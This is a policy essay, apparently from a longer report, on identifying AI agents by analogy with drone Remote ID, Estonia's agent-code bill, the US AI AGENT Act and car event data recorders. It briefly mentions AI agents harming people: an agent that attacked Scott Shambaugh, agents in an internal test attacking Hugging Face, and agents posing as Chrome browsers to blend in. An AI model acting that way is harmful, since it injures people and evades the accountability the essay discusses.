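A drone's serial number stays the same on every flight, so anyone who records it can recognise the drone the next time. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022; RFC 9153) describes this as trivial and gives the example of a company working out a competitor's package delivery routes. The document comes from the IETF, a standards body that also works on signed requests for agents.

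The session ID was meant to solve this problem. It is a single-use identifier, similar to the rotating pseudonyms designed for connected vehicles. An observer who saw the same drone on Monday and Tuesday would see two unrelated numbers, while officials could still trace both to one registration. Only standard Remote ID drones may use session IDs, because the rule requires a broadcast module to send its own serial number.

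No pilot can use a session ID yet. Under the original proposal, private companies would have issued them, according to Defense Daily. The final rule dropped those companies, and Card and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had decided who would issue the IDs instead. Drone U's trade guide, *FAA Remote ID Rules for Drones (2026)*, still describes the FAA as working on a plan. Five years after the final rule, drones that comply by broadcasting still send a permanent identifier, although the rule permits a private one.

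### From internet reporting to local broadcast

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) proposed a different system. Drones would connect to the internet during flight and keep sending their identity and location to private companies, which would store the data so that the FAA could consult it later. The proposal received about 53,000 public comments. The final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), removed the internet requirement and kept only the local broadcast. One of the main reasons was that many rural areas lack a reliable connection.

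Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), welcomed the change. Stanley conceded that any identification system could expose someone who films police at a protest, but argued that the privacy of people on the ground matters more, because drones could become tools of mass surveillance. An identifier that people nearby can read lets them find out about a camera overhead. The internet design would have let a few private companies see every drone flying in the country, while the public saw much less.

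Wing, a drone delivery company, wanted the FAA to allow internet reporting as an alternative to broadcasting, which it thought was worse for privacy. Wing's *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* argues that an aeroplane flying between two airports reveals little about its passengers, but a delivery drone flies from a shop to a particular house, so someone who follows it can learn who receives packages and when. With internet reporting, a person on the ground would see the identity of a drone overhead but not necessarily its whole route, and police would need credentials and a reason to see more.

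Wing has a commercial reason to hide its routes, but Card and colleagues' point about competitors supports Wing's argument. Stanley's objection is also sound, because Wing's design protects customers from their neighbours by giving the complete record to the companies that run the network. Wing and Stanley disagree about which observer is more dangerous.

Local broadcast also protects privacy less in a city than it seems to. A receiver with a one-mile range covers about 3.1 square miles, so roughly 100 receivers, plus some to fill the gaps, could cover New York City's 300 square miles of land. With a two-mile range, about 25 might be enough. Aloft, a company that sells drone airspace software, warned before the final rule that anyone who receives Remote ID data can store and combine it. In Aloft's survey of its own customers, 70% of responses favoured a session ID. Of the respondents, 46%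 would share an operator's phone number with police, but only 7% with the public.

Stanley has nevertheless opposed session IDs for police and large companies, because residents would be unable to tell whether a drone over their home belonged to Amazon, the police or a child down the street. *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026) describes a police officer at a 2025 conference calling Remote ID "a huge problem for law enforcement", because criminals could save a police drone's number and get an alert when the drone appeared. Stanley considers it a benefit that the permanent number exposes the police to the same tracking as everyone else.

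### RaceDayQuads v. FAA

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the rule. Brennan accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for genuine safety and security purposes, but argued that the rule violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches by letting the government track everyone cheaply and without a judge's approval.

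The court rejected the challenge on July 29, 2022. To have the whole rule cancelled, Brennan had to show that every use of it would be illegal. The court found that people nearly always fly drones in the open, where a pilot generally has no reasonable expectation that the drone's location will stay private.

Long-term tracking in public can still be an illegal search. The Supreme Court has ruled against the government for obtaining days of location records from suspects' phones without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit gave three reasons why Remote ID was different:

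- The rule makes owners install equipment but does not tell police to monitor it.
- Flights are short and the signal is local. An FAA survey found that recreational pilots averaged seven flights and 94 minutes in the air each month, or about 0.2% of the time. The FAA had also dropped the plan for companies to log flights, and said it did not intend to log them itself.
- The message contains no name, and the rule allowed only the FAA to match the serial number with a registration, for safety and security purposes. Before police could use the registrations more widely, the government would have to revise its Privacy Act notice and invite public comment.

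The court's reasoning has some weaknesses. The 94-minute figure is for hobbyists, and a delivery drone may fly all day. The court also remarked that a position alone does not reveal whether the pilot is at home, but anyone can check the coordinates on a map. The judges did not rule out a later lawsuit by someone who could show that a particular use of the data had violated their privacy.

The third limit changed in August 2023, when the Department of Transportation added a routine use that lets the FAA disclose registration records to federal, state, tribal, local or foreign agencies investigating a possible violation of any law they enforce. The FAA can also disclose them to detect threats to critical infrastructure. The department followed the procedure the court had described, but the register became much more open than the one the court had approved. The limit on storage has held up better.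 According to the same notice, the FAA does not routinely collect the broadcasts, and any it receives from police go into the file for that investigation.

### Remote ID in use

Pilots have had to comply with the rule since September 16, 2023, although the FAA's guidance for police gives the starting date as March 16, 2024. Police were not ready on either date. *Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the tribal, state and local police it contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was building a way for them to look up registrations but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. When people across the northeastern United States reported mysterious drones late that year, Fox News found that local police still could not search the registration database themselves.

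The FAA introduced a lookup tool called DiSCVR in March 2026, about 30 months after drones were first required to broadcast. Before then, an officer who picked up a broadcast could see the drone's serial number and flight path but had to ask the FAA who the operator was (DroneDJ, 2026). With DiSCVR, an approved officer can enter the serial number to see the drone's registration and any permission it has to fly in controlled airspace.

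Access is still limited. Officers apply through the Department of Homeland Security and need a sponsor there, and the FAA says most police still send their requests through an intermediary. According to the GAO, the Department of Justice chose not to take part. Homeland Security expected to finish its own Remote ID app by the end of August 2025, but the GAO had not been able to confirm that it did.

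The FAA describes DiSCVR mainly as a way to rule out drones that are flying legally. It warns that a search with no result does not show that a flight is illegal, since some drones need no registration. Stanley reports hearing from police and security staff that they can resolve almost all illegal flights by finding the pilot and talking to them. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that the pilot's position, which anyone can read, may be more useful than the name in the closed register.

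Much less is known about how many pilots comply. More than a million drones were registered with the FAA in December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), but registration does not show that a drone is broadcasting. Card and colleagues ask how useful a licence plate system would be if only 90% of cars had plates. In November 2026 the Department of Transportation set up a process with other agencies for choosing equipment to detect and stop unauthorised drones, so officials evidently do not expect every dangerous drone to broadcast its identity.

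### Forged numbers and the IETF's requirements

Remote ID also has no protection against impostors. Card and colleagues point out that any drone can broadcast any serial number, because the basic message format has no way to verify it. A pilot who wanted to fly over a prison could copy the number broadcast by a neighbour's drone, and police who looked it up would go to the neighbour. They describe this as a weakness in the design and don't count forged broadcasts.

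Signing each message, as some agents do with web requests, is harder for drones. To work with ordinary phones, a drone must be able to broadcast over an older form of Bluetooth that leaves 25 bytes for the message, too few for a conventional signature. The broadcast is also one-way, so a phone cannot send the drone a random number to sign.

RFC 9153 sets out what a better system would have to do:

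- A phone with no internet connection must be able to check that the drone owns the identifier it is sending.
- The same check must cover the drone's position and other data.
- The identifier must not help an adversary connect one flight with another.
- Anyone may look up information that the authorities have made public, but private information must be open only to authorised people.

An identifier can meet the first requirement if it is built partly from a hash of the drone's public key, because a forger who copied it would lack the private key needed to sign messages. A drone could also use a new identifier on each flight if it could register them quickly enough. An identifier can therefore be hard to forge without being permanent, but the requirements do not oblige manufacturers to use such identifiers.

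The pilot's position is harder to protect. *UAS Operator Privacy for RemoteID Messages* (Moskowitz, Card and Wiethuechter) proposed encrypting the operator's details, but the draft expired in September 2026. RFC 9153 forbids encrypting safety-critical data if authorised people nearby probably could not read it, and some countries may treat the pilot's position as safety-critical.

The European design that Card and colleagues described in 2022 has a different weakness, in that drones with the same owner are easier to link than under the US rule. Each drone broadcasts an operator registration number as well as its serial number, both in plain text. Authorities use three more characters, which are not broadcast, to verify the registration number in registration databases. Someone who owns two drones would broadcast the same registration number from both, much like the permanent owner identifier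 in Hood's design for agents.

In the US, some drone data may again be sent over the internet. The FAA told the GAO in May 2026 that its coming rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight would provide a path to real-time networked data on drones. Stanley notes that the 2025 proposal for this rule would have private companies manage drone traffic. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on July 10, but that its contents were not yet public.

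### How far the comparison with agents holds

Two parts of Remote ID would work for agents. A hotel could record an agent's number without learning a name, as a homeowner can with a drone, and only authorised people could use a register of agents to match the number to the person responsible. But access to the drone register widened in about a year from FAA enforcement to investigations of nearly any kind, without a vote in Congress or any change to what drones broadcast. Users of agents would have little reason to trust a closed register if an agency could widen access the same way.

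Someone must put a receiver within a few miles of a drone to read its number, but an agent would send its number to every service it visits, anywhere in the world, and the service's computers would probably log it automatically. A company that handles traffic for thousands of websites could collect agents' numbers from all of them. An agent's identifier would therefore be closer to the internet-based design that the FAA abandoned than to the broadcast it kept, and a permanent number would be a greater risk for an agent than for a drone.

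The court's reasons for approving Remote ID would not easily apply to AI agents either. The judges contrasted occasional drone flights with phone records, which can reveal a person's family, political and religious ties. An agent that books a clinic appointment and applies for jobs leaves records more like phone records. If the government required agents to show a permanent number and collected the resulting records, it would have trouble relying on a ruling that concerned 94 minutes of outdoor drone flight a month.

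Agents also have no equivalent of the pilot's position, which lets a police officer walk to a drone's control station. An agent's network address may lead only to a data centre. The IETF's requirements also include a secure way for authorised people to contact the pilot through the identifier, which might suit agents better than a location. Shambaugh had no such way to contact the operator of the matplotlib agent.

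A drone's serial number refers to one aircraft, so if two drones in different cities broadcast the same number at once, at least one broadcast is false. But thousands of copies of an AI agent can share a number and a private key and work at the same time, so duplicates would not reveal a forgery. To be as precise as a drone's serial number, an agent's identifier would have to refer to a single instance, and the operator would need to prevent other copies from reusing it.

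An agent without an identifier is also much harder to notice than a drone without one. People can still see a drone that broadcasts nothing, and the missing signal can draw attention to it, while an agent that presents itself as Chrome blends in with a website's human visitors.

The FAA can require a foreign drone's operator to provide details before the drone flies in US airspace. A foreign agent can reach an American website without any such check, so websites and the companies that host agents would have to do most of the enforcement.

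Identifiers are easier to change for agents than for drones, because agent operators can do it with a software update, while many drone owners had to buy a module. The FAA required permanent numbers first and postponed session IDs, which pilots are still waiting for. An identification rule for agents could require a different pseudonym for each service from the start.

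## Registers of agents and who may search them

An agent's identifier can be traced to a person only if somebody keeps a list that connects the two. The FAA keeps such a list for drones. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill in November 2026 that would create one for AI agents, and a bill in the US Senate would create a very different one.

### Four design choices

The designers of a register must decide whether it lists companies, people or agents. Suppose the hotel in New York complains about the disputed suite. A register of companies that provide agents would lead to the travel company, which would have to check its customer records. A register of people who have agents would lead to the traveller. A register of agents would be the hardest to keep up to date. If 100,000 people each ran two dozen copies of an agent a day, it would gain 2.4 million entries daily, most of them useless by the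 evening.

A voluntary register attracts people who benefit from being on it, while a compulsory one needs someone to turn away the unregistered. Governments can also require registration only for access to something useful, so people who don't want that access don't have to register.

The amount of stored information matters more for privacy than the number of entries. A minimal entry holds a code, a name and a date. A fuller one might include what the agent is allowed to do. The most revealing record is a log of lookups, which a designer might create by accident. If every service queries the register whenever an agent arrives, the register's operator learns the service and time of each visit. After a month, the operator would have a trail of the user's errands much like the one Jeong and colleagues used to infer people's traits.

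A signed credential avoids these queries, but it is harder to cancel. If it is valid for 24 hours, a stolen copy may work for up to 24 hours after the owner reports the theft. The register's operator can shorten that delay by publishing a list of cancelled credentials. Each hotel would download the whole list, so the operator would not learn which guest's agent the hotel was checking.

Finally, the law has to specify who may search the register and what they can search by. An official can investigate an incident by looking up the name attached to a code from a complaint, or investigate a person by looking up everything attached to their name. The same database allows both unless the law or the software rules one out.

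### Estonia's agent code

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it (Ilves, 2026, *Built for Delegation*). Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government writing in a personal capacity, calls the code an address and not a lock. It appears on invoices and class lists, and a thief who knows it gains nothing without the owner's electronic ID and passcodes.

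Estonians also use these codes to act for one another. An accountant files a company's taxes under the accountant's own identity, with rights the company has granted. Each grant records who gives the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Ilves found at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. This arrangement does not cover AI agents. An agent logs in as its user, so the tax office sees only the user and cannot limit the agent to part of what the user may do.

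On June 16, 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to give AI agents official digital identities. People, companies and organisations would be able to give an agent limited powers, such as viewing data without changing it or making payments up to a set amount (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). According to Stan's *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026), the purpose is to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026).

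Despite its name, the code would probably not identify an agent. In the design Ilves described in August, a person would request a second code in the same format as their personal one, perhaps beginning with 9, and a separate register would link it to its owner. The owner could use that code for any software, however often the software changed. The reason, which Ilves takes from Taavi Kotka, another Estonian technologist, is that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day.

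This design skips to the last of the three links in attribution, the one between an account and a legal person. If an agent filed a false tax declaration, the code would be enough for the tax office to find the taxpayer immediately and decide whom to bill, but not to tell which program had prepared the declaration. The taxpayer would therefore need the software's own logs to show that a particular product had failed.

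The code is also a global identifier, which reduces privacy less for Estonians than it would for most people, because their clinic and tax office already use a common number. It adds the fact that software did the work. The loss of privacy would be greater on a job board where someone had registered under an alias.

### The October draft and its critics

According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Estonia's original idea was to let both individuals and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. By October, the draft allowed only individuals to register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. A shared register would link each agent code to a person, so authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting.

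Limiting each person to one agent keeps the register simple, but people could no longer protect themselves by using separate agents for separate parts of their lives. The register would also leave out companies, which run far more agents.

Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications gave other bodies 12 days to comment on its draft law on AI agents. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости, reports that practitioners, state institutions and lawyers criticised the draft, while the other ministries kept quiet. When the deadline passed, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved it.

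Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of feedback. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, said adopting it in its current form could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. He said an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to the ID card or its phone-based alternatives, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

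Ansper argues that a weakly secured agent can undermine the strong security on its owner's bank account. At present a thief who wants to empty an Estonian's account needs the victim's card or phone as well as the passcodes. If the victim registers an agent with authority over payments, and the agent proves its identity with a password saved in a file, the thief can steal the file instead. If the agent has no means of proving its identity, anyone can impersonate it by quoting its code, which Estonians print on invoices, much as any drone can broadcast another drone's serial number.

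The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give AI agents their own identities. Her reply addresses press claims that Estonia was granting rights to bots, which Ilves had also rejected, but it does not address Ansper's point. A tax office can tell a person from that person's agent only if the agent uses its code. An agent that logs in with the user's credentials looks exactly like the user, and the user has no reason to switch to a code until services accept codes and honour their limits.

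Vahtras also defended regulation with the example of an agent that searches for cheap flights and buys a ticket with the user's credit card details. A register would do little to prevent misuse of the card, and a spending limit at the bank would help more. A foreign airline may have no access to the Estonian register, and knowing whom the agent works for does not stop anyone from copying a card number.

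### Cabinet approval

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on November 12 that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique agent code, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The approval came less than five months after the plan was announced, and the bill then needed parliament's approval. Teige thinks the harder question is who authorised an agent's action.

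By then the stated aim had grown again, and the code is now supposed to ensure that what agents do is safe, controlled and tied to a particular person, as well as to distinguish people from their agents. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. A register can tie an action to a person if the agent's proof of identity is sound, but safety and control depend on the agent's permissions and the services that enforce them.

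Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) has a €1 million project, running from May 2026 to April 2028, that is separate from the bill on registering agents. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes plans to test permission checks and evidence of agents' actions in one complete public service, and to establish where a human must approve or sign. If parliament passes the bill quickly, people could be registering agents well before RIA finishes working out what a service needs to check.

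Another Estonian bill would make misuse of state registers easier to notice. Its explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026), describes Andmejälgija (data tracker), an online tool that shows people which queries authorities have made about them. The bill would require state databases to connect to it. If the agent register were one of them, people could find out that an official had looked up their code. American pilots have no such routine way to see searches of the drone register. The tool would not prevent improper searches, and people would have to check it to notice them, but officials who expect their searches to be visible have a reason not to make improper ones.

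### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill would give Americans the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with large online platforms on their behalf. Companies that operate or offer these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21.

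*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, compares the danger to the app that looked like a harmless personality quiz but collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Under the draft, the FTC would evaluate each registered agent within 180 days of its submission, and could approve independent bodies to do some of the vetting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced would presume that a company complies if it has a certificate from such a body, though others could challenge that presumption. The FTC could remove companies that break the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation.

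Only agents that use the access the bill creates would have to register. Large platforms, which the June draft defined as those with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months, would have to maintain an interface through which registered agents could do whatever their users can do. Platforms could refuse unregistered agents. They could also refuse an agent for privacy or security reasons, but would have to publish a report explaining why. The agent's provider would then have time to fix the problem (14 days in the draft) and a right to appeal to the FTC.

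The bill would settle much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Agents would connect through a separate channel, so the store would know it was dealing with an agent and could not turn it away merely for being one. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user, which is roughly how Perplexity's Comet assistant works. A company that prefers not to register could keep building such agents, and its users would not appear in the system.

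### From the agent to its user

Under the bill, it is mostly the platform and the agent's provider that can link an agent to its user, because the platform knows whose account the agent is using and the provider knows its customers. The user authorises the agent with the platform and can withdraw that authorisation at any time. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the FTC would have to ensure that the process is secure and that users can notify the platform of a withdrawal. The standards agency NIST would look for open protocols for this, or write its own. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) lists credentials with a limited scope, checks of whether an agent is registered, and immediate revocation.

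Because the user sends the revocation to the platform, the government does not need to see it. This protects privacy better than a central service that every store contacts about every customer. However, DLA Piper says the FTC's new registry would "track designations" (users' choices of agent) as well as evaluate agents and list trusted providers. Warner's summary mentions only registering providers and evaluating their agents. If the registry did record designations, the FTC would have a list of which people used which agents, and the bill would be much closer to Estonia's approach. The bill's final text or the FTC's rules could easily settle this.

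The detailed evidence would stay with the provider. Agents would have to record their actions in real time and give the records to the user. If the traveller's agent had booked the suite through a large travel platform, the traveller could obtain the record and see whether the agent had ignored a price limit. But under the June draft, the provider need not supply records that the user has told the agent to delete. Deletion lets ordinary people avoid having a long log of their errands kept, but it would also help a fraudster who wanted to remove evidence before a victim complained. The platform would still have its own records of the transaction, but not of the user's instructions to the agent.

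Providers could collect and share user data only as far as the service reasonably requires. They could not sell it or use it for profiling or behavioural advertising. An agent could not pass its authority to anyone else without the user's express, specific and revocable consent. A travel agent that hires another company's agent to find flights, for example, would have to ask the traveller. Users could not waive these protections. Warner's office suggests that providers could earn money from fees, advertising that does not depend on tracking, or possibly affiliate links, as long as the user's interests come first.

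The bill does not limit every reader of the records. It leaves federal privacy laws unchanged, so investigators would have to use their existing legal powers to obtain a provider's records. It would also set up a working group, including the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, to help the FTC develop proposals for protecting businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes. The group might well recommend linking agents more closely to named users.

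S. 5051 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending and likely to change.

| | Estonia, October 2026 draft | AI AGENT Act, United States |
|---|---|---|
| What gets an entry | A person with one agent | A company that provides agents, whose agents the FTC evaluates |
| Compulsory? | No | Only for agents that use large platforms' interfaces |
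| What the register stores | The agent code and the person it belongs to | The company's registration and its commitment to the bill's duties, and perhaps users' choices of agent |
| Who can look things up | Authorities checking whom an agent acts for | The FTC, and platforms checking whether an agent is registered |

### US agencies and their own agents

Other American officials want IDs for agents inside the government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system in August 2026. Security staff had spent years giving each user and device as little access as possible, and now agencies were giving agents everything they needed to work independently. Cossa said the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies,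 and that the intelligence community's own office planned to start testing tools in the autumn.

In February, NIST proposed a similar project for businesses in a concept paper. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary in *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project would demonstrate how they can identify and authorise agents using products already on the market, and would produce a practical guide.

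An organization's register of its own agents is easier to justify than a public one. An agency that gives an agent access to its files already employs the people who use the agent and logs their activity. It can make registration compulsory by refusing access to unregistered agents. Employees lose some privacy, because a log of an agent's work also records the work of the person directing it, but a hospital's list of its own agents need not reveal what a patient's agent does at home.

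### The case against registering personal agents

A more radical objection is that a compulsory register of everyone's agents would become an instrument of mass surveillance. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, the information it has and the task it is doing, so an ID issuer that must confirm the agent is safe has to examine all three. For a personal agent, the information and the task include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Governments and companies already know many of these facts separately. A register would gather them in one place, where software could analyse them together. Courts and independent regulators might restrain a democratic government, but most people live in countries without strong protections of that kind.

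One view is that only businesses and state bodies should need IDs for their agents, just as governments inspect airlines and restaurants but not home cooking. A personal agent would need at most a user account and perhaps the name of its model, and a court could order disclosure of personal data if somebody committed a crime. Estonia would instead start by registering individuals and leave companies for later.

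The objection is strongest against a register that certifies what each instance is doing, which neither proposal would create. Estonia's draft would record that a person has an agent, not what the person told it, and the FTC would evaluate a company's product instead of each customer's copy. Estonia's register would also be voluntary, so people could keep an agent out of it when the errand was sensitive. The worry about Estonia is therefore mainly that officials could later make changes that would each look small, such as adding permissions to each entry, keeping a log of checks, or requiring a code for services that people cannot do without.

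The line between business and personal agents is also hard to draw. The traveller's agent in New York belonged to a travel company, so it would need an ID as a business agent, and if that ID were unique to the traveller's copy, it would reveal as much about the traveller as a personal agent's ID would. Registering the company instead of each copy avoids this, which is a good argument for Warner's starting point. The exemption would also make some harmful agents harder to trace. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh appears to have belonged to a private individual, and a court order could reveal that person's name only if somebody had a record of it.

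### Missing entries and new uses

A register would have identified the operator of that agent only if the operator had chosen to sign up or GitHub had demanded a code. The operator went to some trouble to stay anonymous. People who plan to misuse an agent will avoid a voluntary register, give false details to a compulsory one, or use somebody else's entry. The names in a register will therefore mostly belong to honest people whose agents made mistakes, which would still be of some use to the hotel with an unpaid bill.

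Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when introducing the bill, but an FTC registry would not have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker. The agents were part of an internal test and did not represent any consumer. Even if OpenAI had been a registered provider in good standing, nothing in the traffic would have pointed to it. The bill's requirements for records and security might have mattered more, if they had applied.

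A register of agents and their owners is also a target for theft and tampering. An attacker who copied a simple Estonian register would learn which people use agents and what their codes are, a modest loss because such codes are not secret in Estonia. An attacker who could alter it might link a new code to a stranger and run up debts in that person's name. If the register also listed permissions, a thief could search it for people whose agents can move money.

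Officials with lawful access may be harder to guard against, because they need only a new rule to search for new purposes. The US Department of Transportation opened the drone register to investigations into violations of nearly any law by publishing a notice. A tax authority might want to know who has an agent that trades shares, and a police force might ask for every agent active on a certain night. The police request would succeed only if the register logged every check as well as storing codes and names, so the surest limit on later uses is never to keep that log.

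## Vehicle event recorders: short records with a legal owner

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, usually part of the unit that controls the airbags. It measures the car's speed and braking throughout every journey, erases the readings within seconds, and saves a short stretch of them only if the car crashes. In the United States, the saved data legally belong to the car's owner. In the European Union, the recorder must be unable to store anything that would identify the car.

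### A buffer, a trigger and a fixed list

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, set standards for vehicle event recorders in 2006 in Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule that amends Part 563, the recorder sets aside temporary memory the size of one record. New readings keep replacing the oldest ones, so the memory always covers the last few seconds of driving.

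In a crash, the recorder copies this buffer to permanent memory, along with measurements of the impact. It starts copying when the car's velocity changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or similar device that cannot be reset fires, whichever comes first. A capacitor supplies the power to finish copying, because a crash may cut off the battery. If an airbag fired, the recorder locks the record so that a later event cannot overwrite it.

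Part 563 lists 15 data elements that every recorder it covers must save, including the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brake was on. Other elements, such as steering, must follow the standard format only if the manufacturer chooses to record them. The list does not include names or locations. A typical record with both kinds of element takes up about 929 bytes, roughly as much as 150 words of plain text.

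Manufacturers don't have to install a recorder, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have one that meets the standard. Their manufacturers must also make a tool for downloading the data commercially available. Downloading leaves the original record intact, so an investigator for the other side can check it.

### From 5 seconds to 20

Until 2024, Part 563 required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two readings per second. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to find out how much data investigators need, and the agency hired researchers at Virginia Tech. They studied rear-end crashes, intersection crashes and crashes in which a car leaves the road, which together make up about 70% of passenger vehicle crashes.

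In a national sample of investigated crashes, five seconds of data missed the moment when the driver began to steer away in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of road departures. The researchers then used recordings of ordinary people driving instrumented cars to measure how long drivers' actions last. To cover 90% of cases, a recorder would need 6 seconds for road departures, 12.3 seconds for rear-end crashes and between 16 and 18.6 seconds for intersections, depending on the number of lanes.

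NHTSA chose a recording time of 20 seconds. It also raised the rate to ten readings per second, because a driver could press and release the brake in the half-second between readings at the old rate. The number of readings for each element is the rate multiplied by the recording time, plus one for the starting point.

| | Old rule | December 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crash time | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
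| Readings per second | 2 | 10 |
| Readings of each element | 11 | 201 |
| Readings of the three compulsory pre-crash elements | 33 | 603 |
| Readings if the recorder also saves the four optional ones | 77 | 1,407 |

Carmakers doubted that investigators need 20 seconds of data. General Motors, whose newest recorders already saved 8 seconds, considered that more than enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' group, objected that 20 seconds would capture a lot of driver behaviour with little bearing on the cause of a crash. NHTSA replied that a longer record raises no new privacy concern, since it still identifies nobody. The data alone don't identify anyone, but an investigator who takes them from a particular wreck usually knows whose car it was, and the longer record may reveal that the driver ran a red light. NHTSA lists revealing such behaviour as one of the rule's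 benefits.

No cars have to meet the new standard yet. The 2024 rule set a compliance date of September 1, 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, postponed it. Each large manufacturer must bring 25% of its recorder-equipped vehicles up to the standard in the production year starting September 1, 2028, then 50% and 75% in the next two years, and all of them from September 1, 2031. Small-volume manufacturers have until 2032, and those who alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. NHTSA estimated that upgrading a recorder would cost $0.87 to $2.20, but accepted that a rushed deadline might lead some manufacturers to switch their recorders off.

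### The Driver Privacy Act of 2015

The US Congress decided who owns the record in the same law that ordered the study. Under the Driver Privacy Act, any data that an event recorder retains are the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. Nobody else may access the data, with five exceptions:

- A court or an administrative authority with jurisdiction authorises it. The data must then meet that body's standards for evidence.
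- An owner or lessee consents in writing, electronically or in an audio recording. The consent can be for any purpose, including repairs. Agreeing to a subscription that describes how the data will be retrieved and used also counts.
- Federal investigators retrieve the data in an authorised crash or vehicle safety investigation. They may not disclose the owner's personal information or the vehicle identification number, except that they may give the number to the manufacturer.
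- Someone needs the data to decide whether a crash calls for emergency medical help, or to help provide it.
- Researchers use the data to study traffic safety, without disclosing the owner's personal information or the vehicle identification number.

The police have no exception of their own, so an officer needs consent or an authorisation to read a car's speed from its recorder. Adding a sixth exception would take an act of Congress, whereas the Department of Transportation opened the drone register to many more agencies by publishing a notice.

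The act protects the owner, who may not be the person the data describe. An employer that owns a van also owns the record of how its driver braked, and may read it without asking the driver. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the act requires the permission of "an owner", not necessarily the person who owned the car at the time of the accident. So an insurer that pays for a wrecked car and takes ownership of it seems able to consent to its own request. The subscription exception is also broad, since people rarely read the terms of the services they sign up for.

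The act does not require a technical lock on the data. A vehicle technology group within IEEE, the engineers' association, warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete the data after a crash. The group wanted encrypted keys that would limit access to the owner and people with a legal exception. NHTSA declined to require them in the 2026 rule, saying this was outside the scope of its proposal.

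### How the EU keeps the record from identifying a car

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes event recorders compulsory and requires that nobody can deactivate them. Recorders must also be unable to store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number, or any other information that could identify the car, its owner or its holder. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so up to 10,000 cars could share the rest of the number.

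The recorded data must still identify the car's precise type, variant and version, including its safety systems. Researchers can then learn how a model's automatic braking performed in hundreds of crashes without knowing which individual cars were involved. This protects the owner of a common car better than the owner of a rare one, whose variant may narrow the search to a few vehicles. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, which, as worded, rules out using them to issue speeding fines.

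*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) adds rules on retrieving the data. Investigators read it through a port in the car or, if the crash has broken the port, by connecting directly to the recorder. Manufacturers may not make the data available over a wireless connection, or through any interface that someone could reach without unlocking the car or using tools. They must protect the data against manipulation, and they may not supply it with anything that links it to a natural person.

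These rules have applied to new car models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The first stage covered 41 data elements, according to *EDR in Europe*, a history by the accident analysts' group EUDARTS. Another 23, including seat belt, cruise control and lane departure data, became compulsory for all new cars in July 2026. Recorders became compulsory for new models of trucks and buses in January 2026.

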